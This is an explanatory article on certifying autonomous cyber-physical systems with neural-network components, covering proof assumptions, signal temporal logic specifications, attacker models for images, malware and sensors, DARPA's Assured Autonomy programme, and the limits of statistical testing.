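# Certified cyber-physical autonomy: formal guarantees for autonomous systems with learned components

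## Autonomous systems with learned components, and what a guarantee is

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues a goal with little or no human supervision. Many contain learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules an engineer wrote. Most learned components are neural networks. A formal guarantee about such a system is a mathematical proof that a property, such as a car stopping before an obstacle, holds for every case in a stated model. The proof applies to a real car on the road only if certain assumptions hold, and much of the work in this field is finding, stating and checking those assumptions.

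The best-studied systems of this sort are cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and acts on a physical process in a closed loop. One example is a car that uses a neural network to steer and brake. Similar machines already exist outside the laboratory. Warwick reported in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing had demonstrated a machine-learning-based taxi system on a Cessna Caravan. DARPA (2026), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, described driving software for off-road vehicles that includes neural network models.

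The other kind of system is purely software, such as an agent that guards a hospital's computer network. It collects logs from several hundred machines, a trained model scores each machine for signs of infection, and the agent disconnects the suspicious ones. The infection spreads if the agent acts too late, but a wrong decision may cut off the server that holds the patient records. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, a programme description, lists cyber defence among the military capabilities that rely on autonomy, though the programme concentrated on vehicles.

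### Once round the loop

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. In the sensing step, its camera turns the scene into an array of numbers. In the perception step, a neural network turns the array into a short description, such as "obstacle, 40 metres ahead". A controller then compares that distance with the distance the car needs to stop, and selects a brake command. Actuators press the brake pads. The car slows, road conditions and the behaviour of other drivers may change, and the camera takes its next image from a new position. This loop repeats many times a second.

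Engineers use learning most often for perception, because nobody has a formula for recognizing pedestrians from pixels. They may also replace the controller, which makes the decisions, with a neural network trained by trial and error, or use learning to estimate how the vehicle responds to commands.

An attacker can interfere in more places. They can alter the scene, for instance with paint or stickers on a road sign, blind the camera, or forge messages between the car's computers. An attacker with access to the training data can corrupt that data before the car is built. The hospital's agent is more exposed because its attacker is already inside the environment. The logs come from machines that the attacker may control, so the attacker can write part of the agent's evidence.

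The closed loop also makes errors hard to judge one at a time, because each output changes the next input. After a small steering error, the car is in a slightly different position, and the next image may look less like the training images. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) therefore divides the field into work that checks the learned component alone and work that tries to prove the whole system correct, including the physics.

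### Why ordinary certification does not carry over

Aviation shows the difficulty most clearly, because its rules specify in detail what counts as evidence. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, engineers write requirements, use them to develop a design and then the code, and record the links from each requirement to the code that implements it and from the code back to the requirements. A reviewer can then read the code and check whether it meets the requirement.

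Now try this on the network that finds pedestrians. The requirement is easy to put into English: report every pedestrian within 60 metres. But the code only repeats one small calculation, which Tran and Xiang give as

$$y_i = f\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}x_j + \theta_i\Big)$$

Here the $x_j$ are the inputs to neuron $i$, training sets the weights $w_{ij}$ and the bias $\theta_i$, and $f$ is a simple function such as max(0, x). A reviewer can confirm that the code computes this correctly. But the same code would pass the same review even if the network ignored pedestrians, because only the weights would differ. Large image classifiers have tens to hundreds of millions of such parameters, and no individual parameter can be traced to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) notes, in the standard's terms, that the training process and the weights take the place of source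 code, and that the requirements document specifies neither.

That paper also objects that a trained model may give different outputs for identical inputs. This is true of language models that pick each word by a random draw, but the objection is weak for a steering network, which normally returns the same answer for the same image if its weights and hardware are fixed. The serious problem is the missing requirements, which would still be missing even if the outputs were repeatable.

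Requirement-based testing has the same problem. *RBT4DNN* (2025), a paper on testing neural networks against requirements, describes the usual practice for critical systems. Testers use the specification to group inputs that the software should treat alike, then choose tests that cover the groups. If a program branches at 30 kilometres an hour, a test at 20 is good evidence of how it behaves at 21. Testing a neural network on one input doesn't provide the same evidence about nearby inputs because, as Tran and Xiang note, even slight changes to an input can produce unexpected and wrong outputs.

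It is also unclear when to stop testing. Conventional software tests are expected to run every statement in the program at least once, but a single image does this for a typical image network. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a proposed substitute, neuron coverage, which counts how many neurons the tests activate. However, the research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) cites earlier work in which higher neuron coverage did not necessarily find more faults.

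Regulators and standards bodies accept this diagnosis. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) holds that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, written by a standards committee, analyses why existing aviation standards are not reliable for AI. There is no agreed replacement for those standards. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic review of the candidates (formal verification, runtime monitoring and architectural constraints) that found none sufficient at every level of criticality.

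### From a proof to a claim about the world

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a survey of the assumptions behind published guarantees, presents a scheme that separates the proof from the real world. The scheme has four ingredients and three statements about them.

| Symbol | Meaning | The braking car |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ | the real system | this car, with its tyres, brakes and camera |
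| $e$ | the conditions it meets in operation | road surface, light, traffic, any attacker |
| $m$ | the model in the proof | a point that moves at speed $v$ and brakes at a constant rate after a delay |
| $x$ | artefacts from before deployment | the trained network, its training and test images |
| $\hat{G}$ | abstract guarantee, about $m$ and $x$ | the modelled car stops before the obstacle |
| $G$ | operational guarantee, about $w$ and $e$ | the real car stops before the obstacle |
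| $A$ | assumption, about all four together | the real car, road and network behave as the model has them behave |

With $u = (w, e, m, x)$ for the whole combination, and $\models$ for "satisfies", the scheme is one implication:

$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \;\wedge\; (u \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G)$$

If the guarantee holds for the model, and the assumption holds for this pairing of model and world, then the guarantee holds for the deployed system.

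Some invented round numbers show how it works for the car. Let the car travel at $v$ = 20 metres per second and brake at $b$ = 8 metres per second squared. Let at most $\tau$ = 0.2 seconds pass before the brakes bite, counting one full turn of the loop, and let the network overestimate the distance to the obstacle by at most $\varepsilon$ = 2 metres. The controller brakes as soon as the estimated distance falls to

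$$d = \varepsilon + v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 2 + 4 + 25 = 31 \text{ metres.}$$

When the estimate reaches 31 metres, the true distance is at least 29. The modelled car travels 4 metres during the delay and 25 while braking, so it stops in time. This is $\hat{G}$. Because the argument uses symbols, it covers every speed and braking rate, which no set of test drives could do.

To conclude $G$ from this, someone must also justify $A$. The obstacle must stand still and first come into view at more than 31 metres, and the tyres must deliver a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. On a wet road they might deliver only 4. The car would then need 50 metres to stop but have only 25, and it would hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second even though the proof is correct.

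The 2-metre error bound is the difficult part of $A$ because it concerns the learned component. Engineers estimate it from test images rather than deriving it from physics, and the estimate applies on the road only if the images there come from the same distribution as the test images. Li and colleagues use this "no distribution shift" assumption as their own example because it connects all four ingredients. They warn that when it fails, the error bounds of conformal prediction can no longer be trusted. Conformal prediction turns errors measured on calibration data into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. Even when the assumption holds, the claim about the car is statistical because it depends on such a bound, however rigorous the rest of the argument is.

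An attacker who can make the network report 45 metres when the true distance is 25 can violate the error bound on purpose, so a low failure rate on ordinary images does not protect against attack. $A$ must therefore specify what the attacker can and cannot do. Li and colleagues left the literature on cyber-physical security out of their survey, but their scheme can cover attacks by treating the attacker as part of $e$.

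A false assumption does not imply that the car will crash, but it removes the implication's reason for believing that it won't. Although Li and colleagues define an assumption as a necessary condition, $A$ serves as a sufficient condition in the formula, so it has to contain everything the transfer to the real world needs. If $A$ omits even one such item, such as the obstacle standing still, the claim is unsupported even if every listed assumption is true.

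They also require that an assumption could be true and could turn out false. If no real configuration satisfies $A$, the implication holds trivially and gives no information about the system. An assumption that nothing could refute, such as "the environment behaves reasonably", cannot be checked.

For the hospital's agent, the assumptions needed in $A$ depend on the property chosen. "The agent never cuts off the patient-record server without a human's approval" concerns the agent's own actions, and its proof needs little more than correct code and an accurate list of machines. The hospital wants "No infection spreads past three machines", which is much harder to support because it needs assumptions about how infections move, how far the logs can be trusted and what the attacker knows.

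### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

On 16 August 2017, DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy, a large research programme on proofs about learned systems. Its manager, Sandeep Neema, explained the need for it in *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for prospective bidders. According to the briefing, engineers can provide safety assurance for manual brake-by-wire, but not for a car that brakes by itself to avoid collisions, using a camera, a trained perception network and a controller that adapts. Neema also considered it impractical to demonstrate safety statistically through test driving, citing a RAND Corporation estimate that this would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and 6 billion dollars.

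DARPA's central idea for the programme was continual assurance, in which engineers make a provisional safety argument at design time and monitors check and update it during operation, as the system and its surroundings change. Older practice assumed that a system does not learn or change after deployment, so engineers could finish the safety argument beforehand. In terms of the implication, continual assurance means that engineers prove $\hat{G}$ in advance and the running system keeps testing $A$. For this reason, Neema's briefing calls the design phase's output "conditional evidence". It also gave illustrative targets for the final phase: designs with four to six learned components, monitors that use no more than 10% of the system's computing resources, and a thousandth of the 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials then usual.

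DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reported results from the programme's first 18 months. On a small Boeing test aircraft, the new methods detected an obstacle during taxiing and steered round it, and stopped the aircraft when something obscured the camera or added noise to its images. Collins Aerospace, which led one of the teams, put a simulated defect into the learned component of Boeing's taxi system and showed a monitor intervening. These demonstrations are evidence that the monitors catch the faults chosen for testing. The programme aimed to guarantee safety "in adversarial environments", but none of the taxi tests that DARPA described involved an opponent trying to get past the monitor.

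Researchers used proof for only part of another of the programme's vehicles, an underwater robot that follows pipes and cables. According to Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, they verified both the networks that interpret the robot's sonar images and some aspects of the closed loop, and also relied on simulation and monitoring. The programme also produced a public collection of tools for verification, runtime monitoring and safety arguments, which DARPA's *Assured Autonomy Tools Portal* (2021) describes.

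European regulators have since taken a more cautious position on systems that keep learning. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that its proposed framework rules out adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI. Continual assurance would still be useful under such a rule, because the environment keeps changing even when the network is fixed.

### What is still missing in 2026

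Farrell and colleagues write that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved". The agenda by Zheng and colleagues, which shares an author (Ivan Ruchkin) with the assumptions survey, gives more specific reasons. It deals with systems that include foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as those that process language and images together. But its four open problems apply equally to the simpler car, and each concerns a different part of the implication.

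The first concerns $G$ itself. Safety requirements come as regulations, accident reports and unspoken expectations, and "maintain a safe distance" has no exact meaning until someone specifies the speeds, the weather and the exceptions. Language models can draft formal versions, but a draft can be well-formed logic and still omit an important exception.

The software's description of the world can also differ from the world itself. Zheng and colleagues observe that if perception drops a pedestrian from its list of objects, everything downstream may be formally correct about a world that does not exist. This is a failure of $A$, and a better proof of $\hat{G}$ would not repair it. They want each component to pass on its output together with the output's uncertainty and the conditions under which it is valid.

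The third problem is composition. A real system comes with many partial results, such as a robustness proof for one network, a failure rate from simulation, and a monitor with a tested threshold. None of these implies the whole system is safe, and there is no settled theory of how to combine them. Zheng and colleagues rightly argue against merging them into a single confidence score, because a proof and a failure rate stop being valid under different conditions, and a merged score hides which conditions matter.

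Finally, an assumption that was true on the day of certification may be false a year later, because manufacturers update models, sensors age and traffic changes. The agenda calls for safety arguments that record which claim rests on which assumption, so that replacing one component means redoing only the parts of the argument that depended on it.

Zheng and colleagues consider outright verification of a general-purpose model technically remote. They propose letting the learned component suggest actions while a simpler, verified mechanism decides whether each action may be sent to the brakes. They present this as a research agenda and report no deployed system that combines all its parts.

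## Writing the claim: property, operating conditions and attacker

A proof needs an exact statement to prove, and requirements are rarely written that precisely. Virginia Tech's project page *Certification for Robust Cognitive Control Autonomous Vehicles Countering Cyber Attack* states that in US naval aviation, vehicles in a contested environment "must operate through cyberattacks". That requirement is too vague to prove or refute. It is unclear whether an aircraft that turns back after an attack counts as operating, and "cyberattacks" covers both a jammed receiver and a stolen maintenance password. The engineer has to specify what the aircraft must do, under which conditions, and against what sort of attacker.

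### The property

Local robustness is a property of the learned component alone: its answer stays the same when someone alters the input slightly. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, write it as

$$f(x) = f(x') \quad \text{for all } x' \in \mathcal{N}(x)$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is one particular input, and the neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(x)$ is the set of altered versions that the claim covers. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign has no bearing on the next photograph. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula either, so a classifier that calls every sign a speed limit is perfectly robust.

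For the whole control loop, engineers usually want the state $x(t)$ to stay in a safe set $S$, or to reach a goal set $R$ in time:

$$x(t) \in S \ \text{ for all } t \in [0,T] \qquad\qquad x(t) \in R \ \text{ for some } t \in [0,T]$$

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify such loops, with benchmarks of both forms. In one, a cruise controller must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel at its own speed, for 5 seconds after the car in front slows down. In another, a cart on a spring must, at some moment within 5 seconds, have a position between −0.1 and 0.2 and a velocity between −0.9 and −0.6. At those velocities the cart leaves the goal region within half a second, so this formula is wrong if the designer wanted the cart to stay there.

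### Signal temporal logic

Real requirements combine such pieces, and signal temporal logic (STL) can express the combinations. Its smallest formulas compare a measured quantity with a threshold. Larger formulas are built from these with "and", "or", "not" and three temporal operators. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines these operators over a time interval from $a$ to $b$. The formula $G_{[a,b]}\phi$ ("always") holds if $\phi$ holds at every time in the interval, and $F_{[a,b]}\phi$ ("eventually") holds if $\phi$ holds at some time in it. The formula $\phi_1\,U_{[a,b]}\,\phi_2$ ("until") holds if $\phi_2$ holds at some time in the interval and $\phi_1$ holds up to then.

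Take the braking car again, and start the clock when the controller decides to brake. With $d$ for the true distance to the obstacle in metres and $v$ for the speed in metres per second, one reasonable requirement is

$$\varphi = G_{[0,5]}(d \ge 1) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,5]}(v \le 0.1)$$

The property requires that, over the next five seconds, the car stays at least a metre from the obstacle and at some point practically stops. Both requirements are needed, because a car still rolling after five seconds with a metre left would meet the distance requirement, and a car that stopped by hitting the obstacle would meet the stopping requirement.

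STL also has a numerical version, called robustness, which measures how far a formula is from failing. (It is unrelated to the robustness of a classifier.) The condition $d \ge 1$ scores $d - 1$, "and" takes the smaller score, "always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum:

$$\rho(\varphi) = \min\Big(\min_{t}\,(d(t)-1),\ \max_{t}\,(0.1-v(t))\Big)$$

If the estimate is 2 metres too high, the earlier rule of braking at an estimated 31 metres stops the car just touching the obstacle. Then $d$ falls to 0, $\rho$ is −1 and $\varphi$ fails. If the car brakes at an estimated 33 metres instead, with the same error, it stops 2 metres short, and $\rho = \min(1,\,0.1) = 0.1$. A positive score implies that the formula holds and a negative score that it fails, a result that *GradSTL* (2025) credits to Maler and Nickovic. The 0.1 comes from the speed condition, so it is a margin in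 metres per second, not a distance of 10 centimetres. Taking the minimum treats metres and metres per second as the same unit.

Definitions also differ between papers. A car that brakes at 32 metres stops exactly 1 metre short, so it satisfies $d \ge 1$ with a score of 0. However, *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) counts a formula as satisfied only if the score is above 0. Its printed definition of "until" also swaps the roles of the two operands, so "brakes until stationary" would require the car to be stationary until it brakes. A claim in STL should therefore include the definitions it uses.

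The English original can be ambiguous too. In "stop or change lane within five seconds", the deadline may apply to both actions or only to the lane change. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes a method that preserves such ambiguity and leaves a person to choose the intended meaning.

### The operating domain

The formula describes a single run of the system, and the operating domain determines which runs the claim covers. For the car, the domain might require a speed of at most 20 metres per second, a deceleration of at least 8 metres per second squared, and a stationary obstacle that comes into view more than 33 metres away. Each of these conditions is specific enough to check, unlike "good weather".

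In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues do this for a drone. They describe its surroundings by the positions of obstacles and no-fly zones and by altitude limits, and put bounds on all of them. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, then searches within those bounds for an environment and a flight that together violate the mission requirements. If it finds one, the engineers have a concrete scenario to study. If it proves that none exists, the requirements hold in every environment within the bounds, which testing on a finite number of maps could not establish. The result applies to a simplified drone that moves in discrete steps, and it does not cover sites with even one more obstacle than the bounds allow.

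Conditions on sensors need the same precision. Li and colleagues single out a control paper whose safety guarantee assumes that at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements are missing. A simple onboard counter can check this assumption.

### The attacker model

An attacker model specifies what the attacker can see, change and choose. The cautious assumption is that the attacker can see everything. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model, its source of randomness and the certification method, and who has unlimited computing power. Specifying what the attacker can change is much harder, particularly for inputs other than images.

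An image is a grid of numbers, so one can subtract one image from another. A common attacker model allows every altered image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \{x' : \lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

This works because all the images in the set look the same to a person, so the right answer doesn't change. It has limits even for cars, since a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a lot.

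A malicious program has no such distance. Inserting one byte at the front shifts every later byte by one place, so nearly the whole file differs in a position-by-position comparison. Adding 0.07 to a byte, as one might to a pixel, doesn't produce a valid byte. A single careless change can also stop the program from running, and a file that doesn't run does no harm even if it evades the detector.

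Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints on a realistic attack. The attacker can make only certain changes to a program, such as adding code but not removing it. The altered program must still do its job, which they define as passing a set of tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike. It must also look plausible to a human who inspects it, and survive preprocessing, such as a step that strips out unused code before the classifier runs.

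Each of these constraints becomes an assumption once it enters the claim. Leaving one out is safe, but the proof may fail because the claim then also covers attackers who don't exist. It is dangerous to include a constraint that real attackers can ignore. The plausibility constraint, for instance, would be a mistake for the hospital's agent if that agent acts on files that no analyst ever looks at.

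Classifiers usually work on features, which are numbers computed from the program, such as whether it calls a particular function. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack with a real program is possible only if an attack on the features is possible. So if a defender shows that no permitted change to the features alters the verdict, no real program can alter it, as long as the permitted changes include everything a real program could cause. That condition is easy to miss because an attacker who adds one function call may also have to import a library, which changes other features.

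Bounds on features also often admit inputs that an attacker could not produce. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares attacks that change feature values to a tool that modifies real Windows malware. Even the feature attacks that respected some known dependencies between features did not guarantee that a real program could have the resulting values.

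Huang and colleagues instead use edit distance, the smallest number of byte deletions, insertions and substitutions that turns one file into another. They defend it as a rough measure of the attacker's effort because many known attacks make small edits one after another. This argument is fair for those attacks, but it doesn't cover an attacker who pastes in a large block of harmless code, since inserting 50,000 bytes may take no more effort than inserting 50. Their method also allows counting edits by machine instruction, but that doesn't solve this problem.

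Network traffic is somewhat easier, because the possible changes are few and physical. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists padding packets, delaying them and inserting dummy packets. An attacker model can cap each change separately, so it doesn't have to combine milliseconds and bytes in a single distance. The changes are also mostly in one direction, since a sender can always pad a packet but cannot shorten it without moving its contents elsewhere. In *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, Jin and Apostolaki (2025) likewise look for traffic that fools a classifier and that an attacker could actually produce.

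A model of a spoofed sensor should cover how steadily the attacker can maintain the error and how the error moves, as well as its size in each reading. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and show why with a worked example. An attacker shines false signals into a car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to create a vehicle that isn't there. Modern sensors make it difficult to fake a vehicle close enough (under 5 metres) to trigger hard braking directly, but faking a moving vehicle farther away is feasible. If the attacker sustains it over many frames, the car's prediction software may extend its path into the car's own, causing the car to brake. Zhang and colleagues grade attacks on precision, continuity and intensity, but only as low, medium or high. A proof would need numerical limits, such as at most $k$ false frames in any $m$.

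They also stress that fooling one component doesn't necessarily harm the vehicle, because other sensors or later software may cancel the error. The ghost attack makes the car stop for an obstacle that isn't there. This doesn't violate $\varphi$, even though a lorry behind could hit the car. To cover this case, the engineer must add a property that forbids hard braking without an obstacle.

| Attacker alters | Candidate model | Fits | Misses or overcounts |
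|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | each pixel changes by at most $\varepsilon$ | faint noise over the whole image | stickers, paint, glare |
| Malicious program | bounded changes to features | attacks computed on features | may match no real program; may omit side effects |
| Malicious program | at most $r$ byte edits | many small edits | large inserted blocks; also counts broken programs |
| Malicious program | listed transformations that pass function tests | attackers with known tools | new transformations; behaviour outside the tests |
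| Traffic flow | separate caps on padding, delay and dummy packets | disguising an existing flow | a redesigned protocol |
| Spoofed sensor | error of at most $\varepsilon$ per reading | small, noise-like interference | ghost objects |
| Spoofed sensor | limits on a false object's place, motion and duration | ghost objects | better spoofing equipment than the limits assume |

An attacker who moves from machine to machine through a hospital network needs a model built from steps rather than distances.

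### What published claims leave out

Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 to see which assumptions and guarantees researchers write down. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and gave each one or more labels. Safety made up 27% of the 496 guarantee labels and security 1%. They point out that the survey did not target security papers, so the low security figure is poor evidence that researchers neglect security.

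The survey's findings on perception are more worrying. Modelling assumptions made up 53.8% of the assumption labels, and sensing and perception together only 8.5%. Perception assumptions also had a smaller share among safety guarantees than among performance guarantees, even though missing an obstacle can obviously make a car unsafe. Papers seldom stated assumptions about neural networks, and the stated ones mostly concerned properties imposed in training, such as a limit on how fast the output changes with the input. The true gap may be smaller, since the survey may have counted some of these assumptions under its broad "system abstraction" label and page limits may have led authors to leave out others, but readers can't check assumptions that a paper omits.

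### How claims go wrong

Engineers can accidentally write assumptions that nothing can satisfy, which makes a claim trivially true. For example, one line of the car's operating domain might require the obstacle to come into view more than 33 metres away, while another limits the camera's range to 30 metres. Under these two conditions, even "the car never brakes" holds. Engineers can detect such a vacuous claim by removing the property and having the solver search for any run that meets all the assumptions. This check matters for methods like the drone analysis, where success means that no violating scenario exists, because contradictory assumptions produce the same result. An if-then property needs a second check. "If an obstacle is within 31 metres, the car brakes" holds trivially on an empty road, so the solver should also find a run in which an obstacle appears.

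Weak claims are harder to catch, because their proofs succeed. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) warns that verification tools don't protect users who misunderstand the property they wrote. Reading the property carefully may not help much. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether sets of STL constraints would keep an agent safe and let it finish a capture-the-flag game. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They also leaned towards approval, which made them more accurate on valid specifications and less accurate on invalid ones. The 45% figure comes from one simple game and needn't hold for specialists reviewing a braking requirement, but a reviewer who leans towards approval is more likely to miss a weak claim. A better check is to test the claim on systems known to be bad.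 The claim is too weak if it holds for a car that never leaves the garage, or for a malware detector that calls every file harmless.

Engineers can also weaken a claim through its conditions. In the competition's collision-avoidance benchmark, neural networks advise a pilot, who chooses from a small set of accelerations. The full claim covers every choice, but tools that cannot handle this efficiently may fix one choice per step. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, the tool CORA verified the claim when the pilot always took the middle option, but found a violation when the pilot took the option that brought the aircraft closer together. Rerunning the proof with the least favourable choice in place of each convenient one exposes this kind of weakness.

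Finally, a claim may hold only from a few starting states. In the same benchmark, even with the middle option, CORA verified initial climb rates of −19.5 and −22.5 but found violations at −25.5 and −28.5. On a cart-pole balancing benchmark, it succeeded only after its developers cut the range of each of the four starting variables to 40%, which leaves $0.4^4$, or about 2.6%, of the original set. The controller may well work on the full set, since CORA's failure to verify it is not a counterexample, but nobody has proved that it does. Li and colleagues recommend that authors report the shape and size of the starting set and test how the result changes with its size. Simulating from just outside the set takes little extra effort, and one bad run there shows that the claim cannot extend that far.

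## Choosing between statistical and formal guarantees

The braking car's safety argument joined a proof about stopping distances to an error bound estimated from test images. These are different kinds of claim. Let $X$ be the set of cases in the model, such as every combination of speed, distance and braking rate in the operating domain. A formal guarantee covers every member of that set:

$$\text{for all } x \in X:\ \text{the system meets its requirement in case } x$$

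A statistical guarantee also needs a distribution $D$, which specifies how often each case occurs. Let $p$ be the probability that the system fails in a case picked at random from $D$. Nobody knows $p$, so engineers test a sample of cases and compute an upper limit $\bar p$ from the results. The guarantee is

$$\Pr(p \le \bar p) \ge 1-\delta$$

where the probability is over the samples the engineers might have drawn. With $\delta = 0.01$, the method gives a limit that is too low for at most 1% of samples. This is a fact about the method, and it doesn't mean that this particular car has a 99% chance of meeting the limit.

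Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose the braking software fails only when two sensor readings arrive in the same microsecond, which happens once in a hundred million drives. Ten thousand test drives will almost certainly go well, and the failure rate is tiny, but the claim that the software works in every case is false. The earlier proof that the car stops assumes dry-road braking. If a fifth of all drives take place on wet roads, the proof is still correct, but the car may fail to stop in up to a fifth of its drives.

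| | Formal guarantee | Statistical guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | no failure in any modelled case | failure rate at most $\bar p$, with confidence $1-\delta$ |
| Needs | a model that a verifier can handle | random cases from the conditions of use, and a way to recognize a failure |
| Rare failures | covered if they are in the model | usually unseen if rarer than about one in $n$, for $n$ tests |
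| No longer applies when | the world departs from the model | cases come from another distribution |
| Attackers | covered if the model includes all their options | not covered by ordinary sampling |

The choice often depends on the component. Engineers can prove a stopping distance, but they have to measure how well a network finds pedestrians. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes probabilistic guarantees as more feasible for complex systems, though they can miss rare events. Participants also worried that a system designed around exaggerated worst cases could become so cautious that it is less safe. A car that brakes hard at every shadow would be an example.

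### What failure-free testing can show

The simplest statistical guarantee comes from a run of tests without a failure. If each of $n$ independent trials fails with the same probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is

$$(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$$

If $p$ were larger than $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, this chance would be below $\delta$. After $n$ failure-free trials, engineers can therefore claim, with confidence $1-\delta$, that

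$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

At 99% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 4.6, so a thousand drives without a failure show that the failure rate is at most 0.46% per drive. Showing a rate of at most one failure in a billion hours takes 4.6 billion failure-free hours, which is about 525,000 years of continuous driving for one car, or 525 years for a fleet of a thousand. A single failure raises the total to about 6.6 billion hours. Strictly speaking, retraining the network restarts the count, because the earlier hours tested a different system.

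In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made the classic case that testing cannot confirm such figures. They considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or about $10^{10}$ hours between failures on average. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with a single test system and 114 years with 10,000 of them.

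They then considered whether the record of past repairs could shorten the testing. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolates it. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, which nobody could check either, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding just the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

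Redundancy doesn't remove the limit on what testing can show. Three programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours would produce simultaneous errors at only about $3\times10^{-8}$ per hour if they failed independently. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and shared errors were far more common than independence would predict. If the true rate of shared errors were $10^{-7}$ per hour, testers would need over a thousand years for a reasonable chance of seeing one. There is even less reason to expect two neural networks trained on the same images to fail independently.

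### Prior evidence and rare-event simulation

Engineers rarely know nothing about a system before they test it, so one reply to Butler and Finelli is to count what they already know. Bayesian statistics does this by starting from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses belief about the failure rate before testing. Take a prior worth $b$ failure-free hours, meaning that its probability for a rate above $\lambda$ is $e^{-b\lambda}$. After $t$ further hours without a failure, that probability becomes

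$$e^{-(b+t)\lambda}$$

A 99% belief that the failure rate is below one per billion hours again requires $b+t$ to be 4.6 billion hours. If testing supplies 10,000 of those hours, prior belief has to supply nearly all of the total. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument in 1993. The same calculation shows that, with almost no prior knowledge, a system that has run for $t$ hours without failing has only an even chance of surviving another $t$ hours.

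Strong prior evidence does exist for some software. Suppose a complex program fails on at most one demand in 10,000, a rate that tests can establish, and a much simpler backup has a proof that engineers consider 99.9% likely to be free of mistakes. Both fail only if the first program fails and the backup is imperfect. If those two events are independent, the probability is at most $10^{-4}\times10^{-3}=10^{-7}$ per demand. The 99.9% is the weak point because it is a judgement about a proof, not a measured frequency. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case, and that an engineer who merely follows a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk.

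Rare-event simulation generates dangerous cases much more often than they really occur, then corrects for the difference. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in dense fog once in a million driving hours. If the car handles 4,600 simulated encounters of this kind without a failure, it fails in at most one in a thousand of them, with 99% confidence. Multiplying this failure rate by the frequency of the encounters gives at most one such failure in a billion driving hours, from a simulation that might run overnight.

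The arithmetic is right, but the billion-hour figure now depends on whether such encounters are that rare and whether simulated fog affects the camera as real fog does, and the simulation tested neither. The figure also covers only failures that happen in fog, and it omits any failure that nobody thought to simulate, however common. Butler and Finelli similarly objected to accelerated testing in general because someone must also decide whether each output was correct, which can take longer than running the test.

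### Conformal prediction

Failure-free testing requires engineers to fix the limit for a failure in advance, whereas conformal prediction calculates that limit from data. For the car, the limit is the error bound in the braking rule, so let the score $s$ be the estimated distance minus the true distance. Engineers collect the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ on calibration images that they didn't use for training. They want a bound that the next score, $s_{n+1}$, probably won't exceed.

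The method needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the $n+1$ cases is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. Successive frames from a single drive usually don't, because they resemble each other more than they resemble a frame from a later drive. Engineers should therefore take one image per drive.

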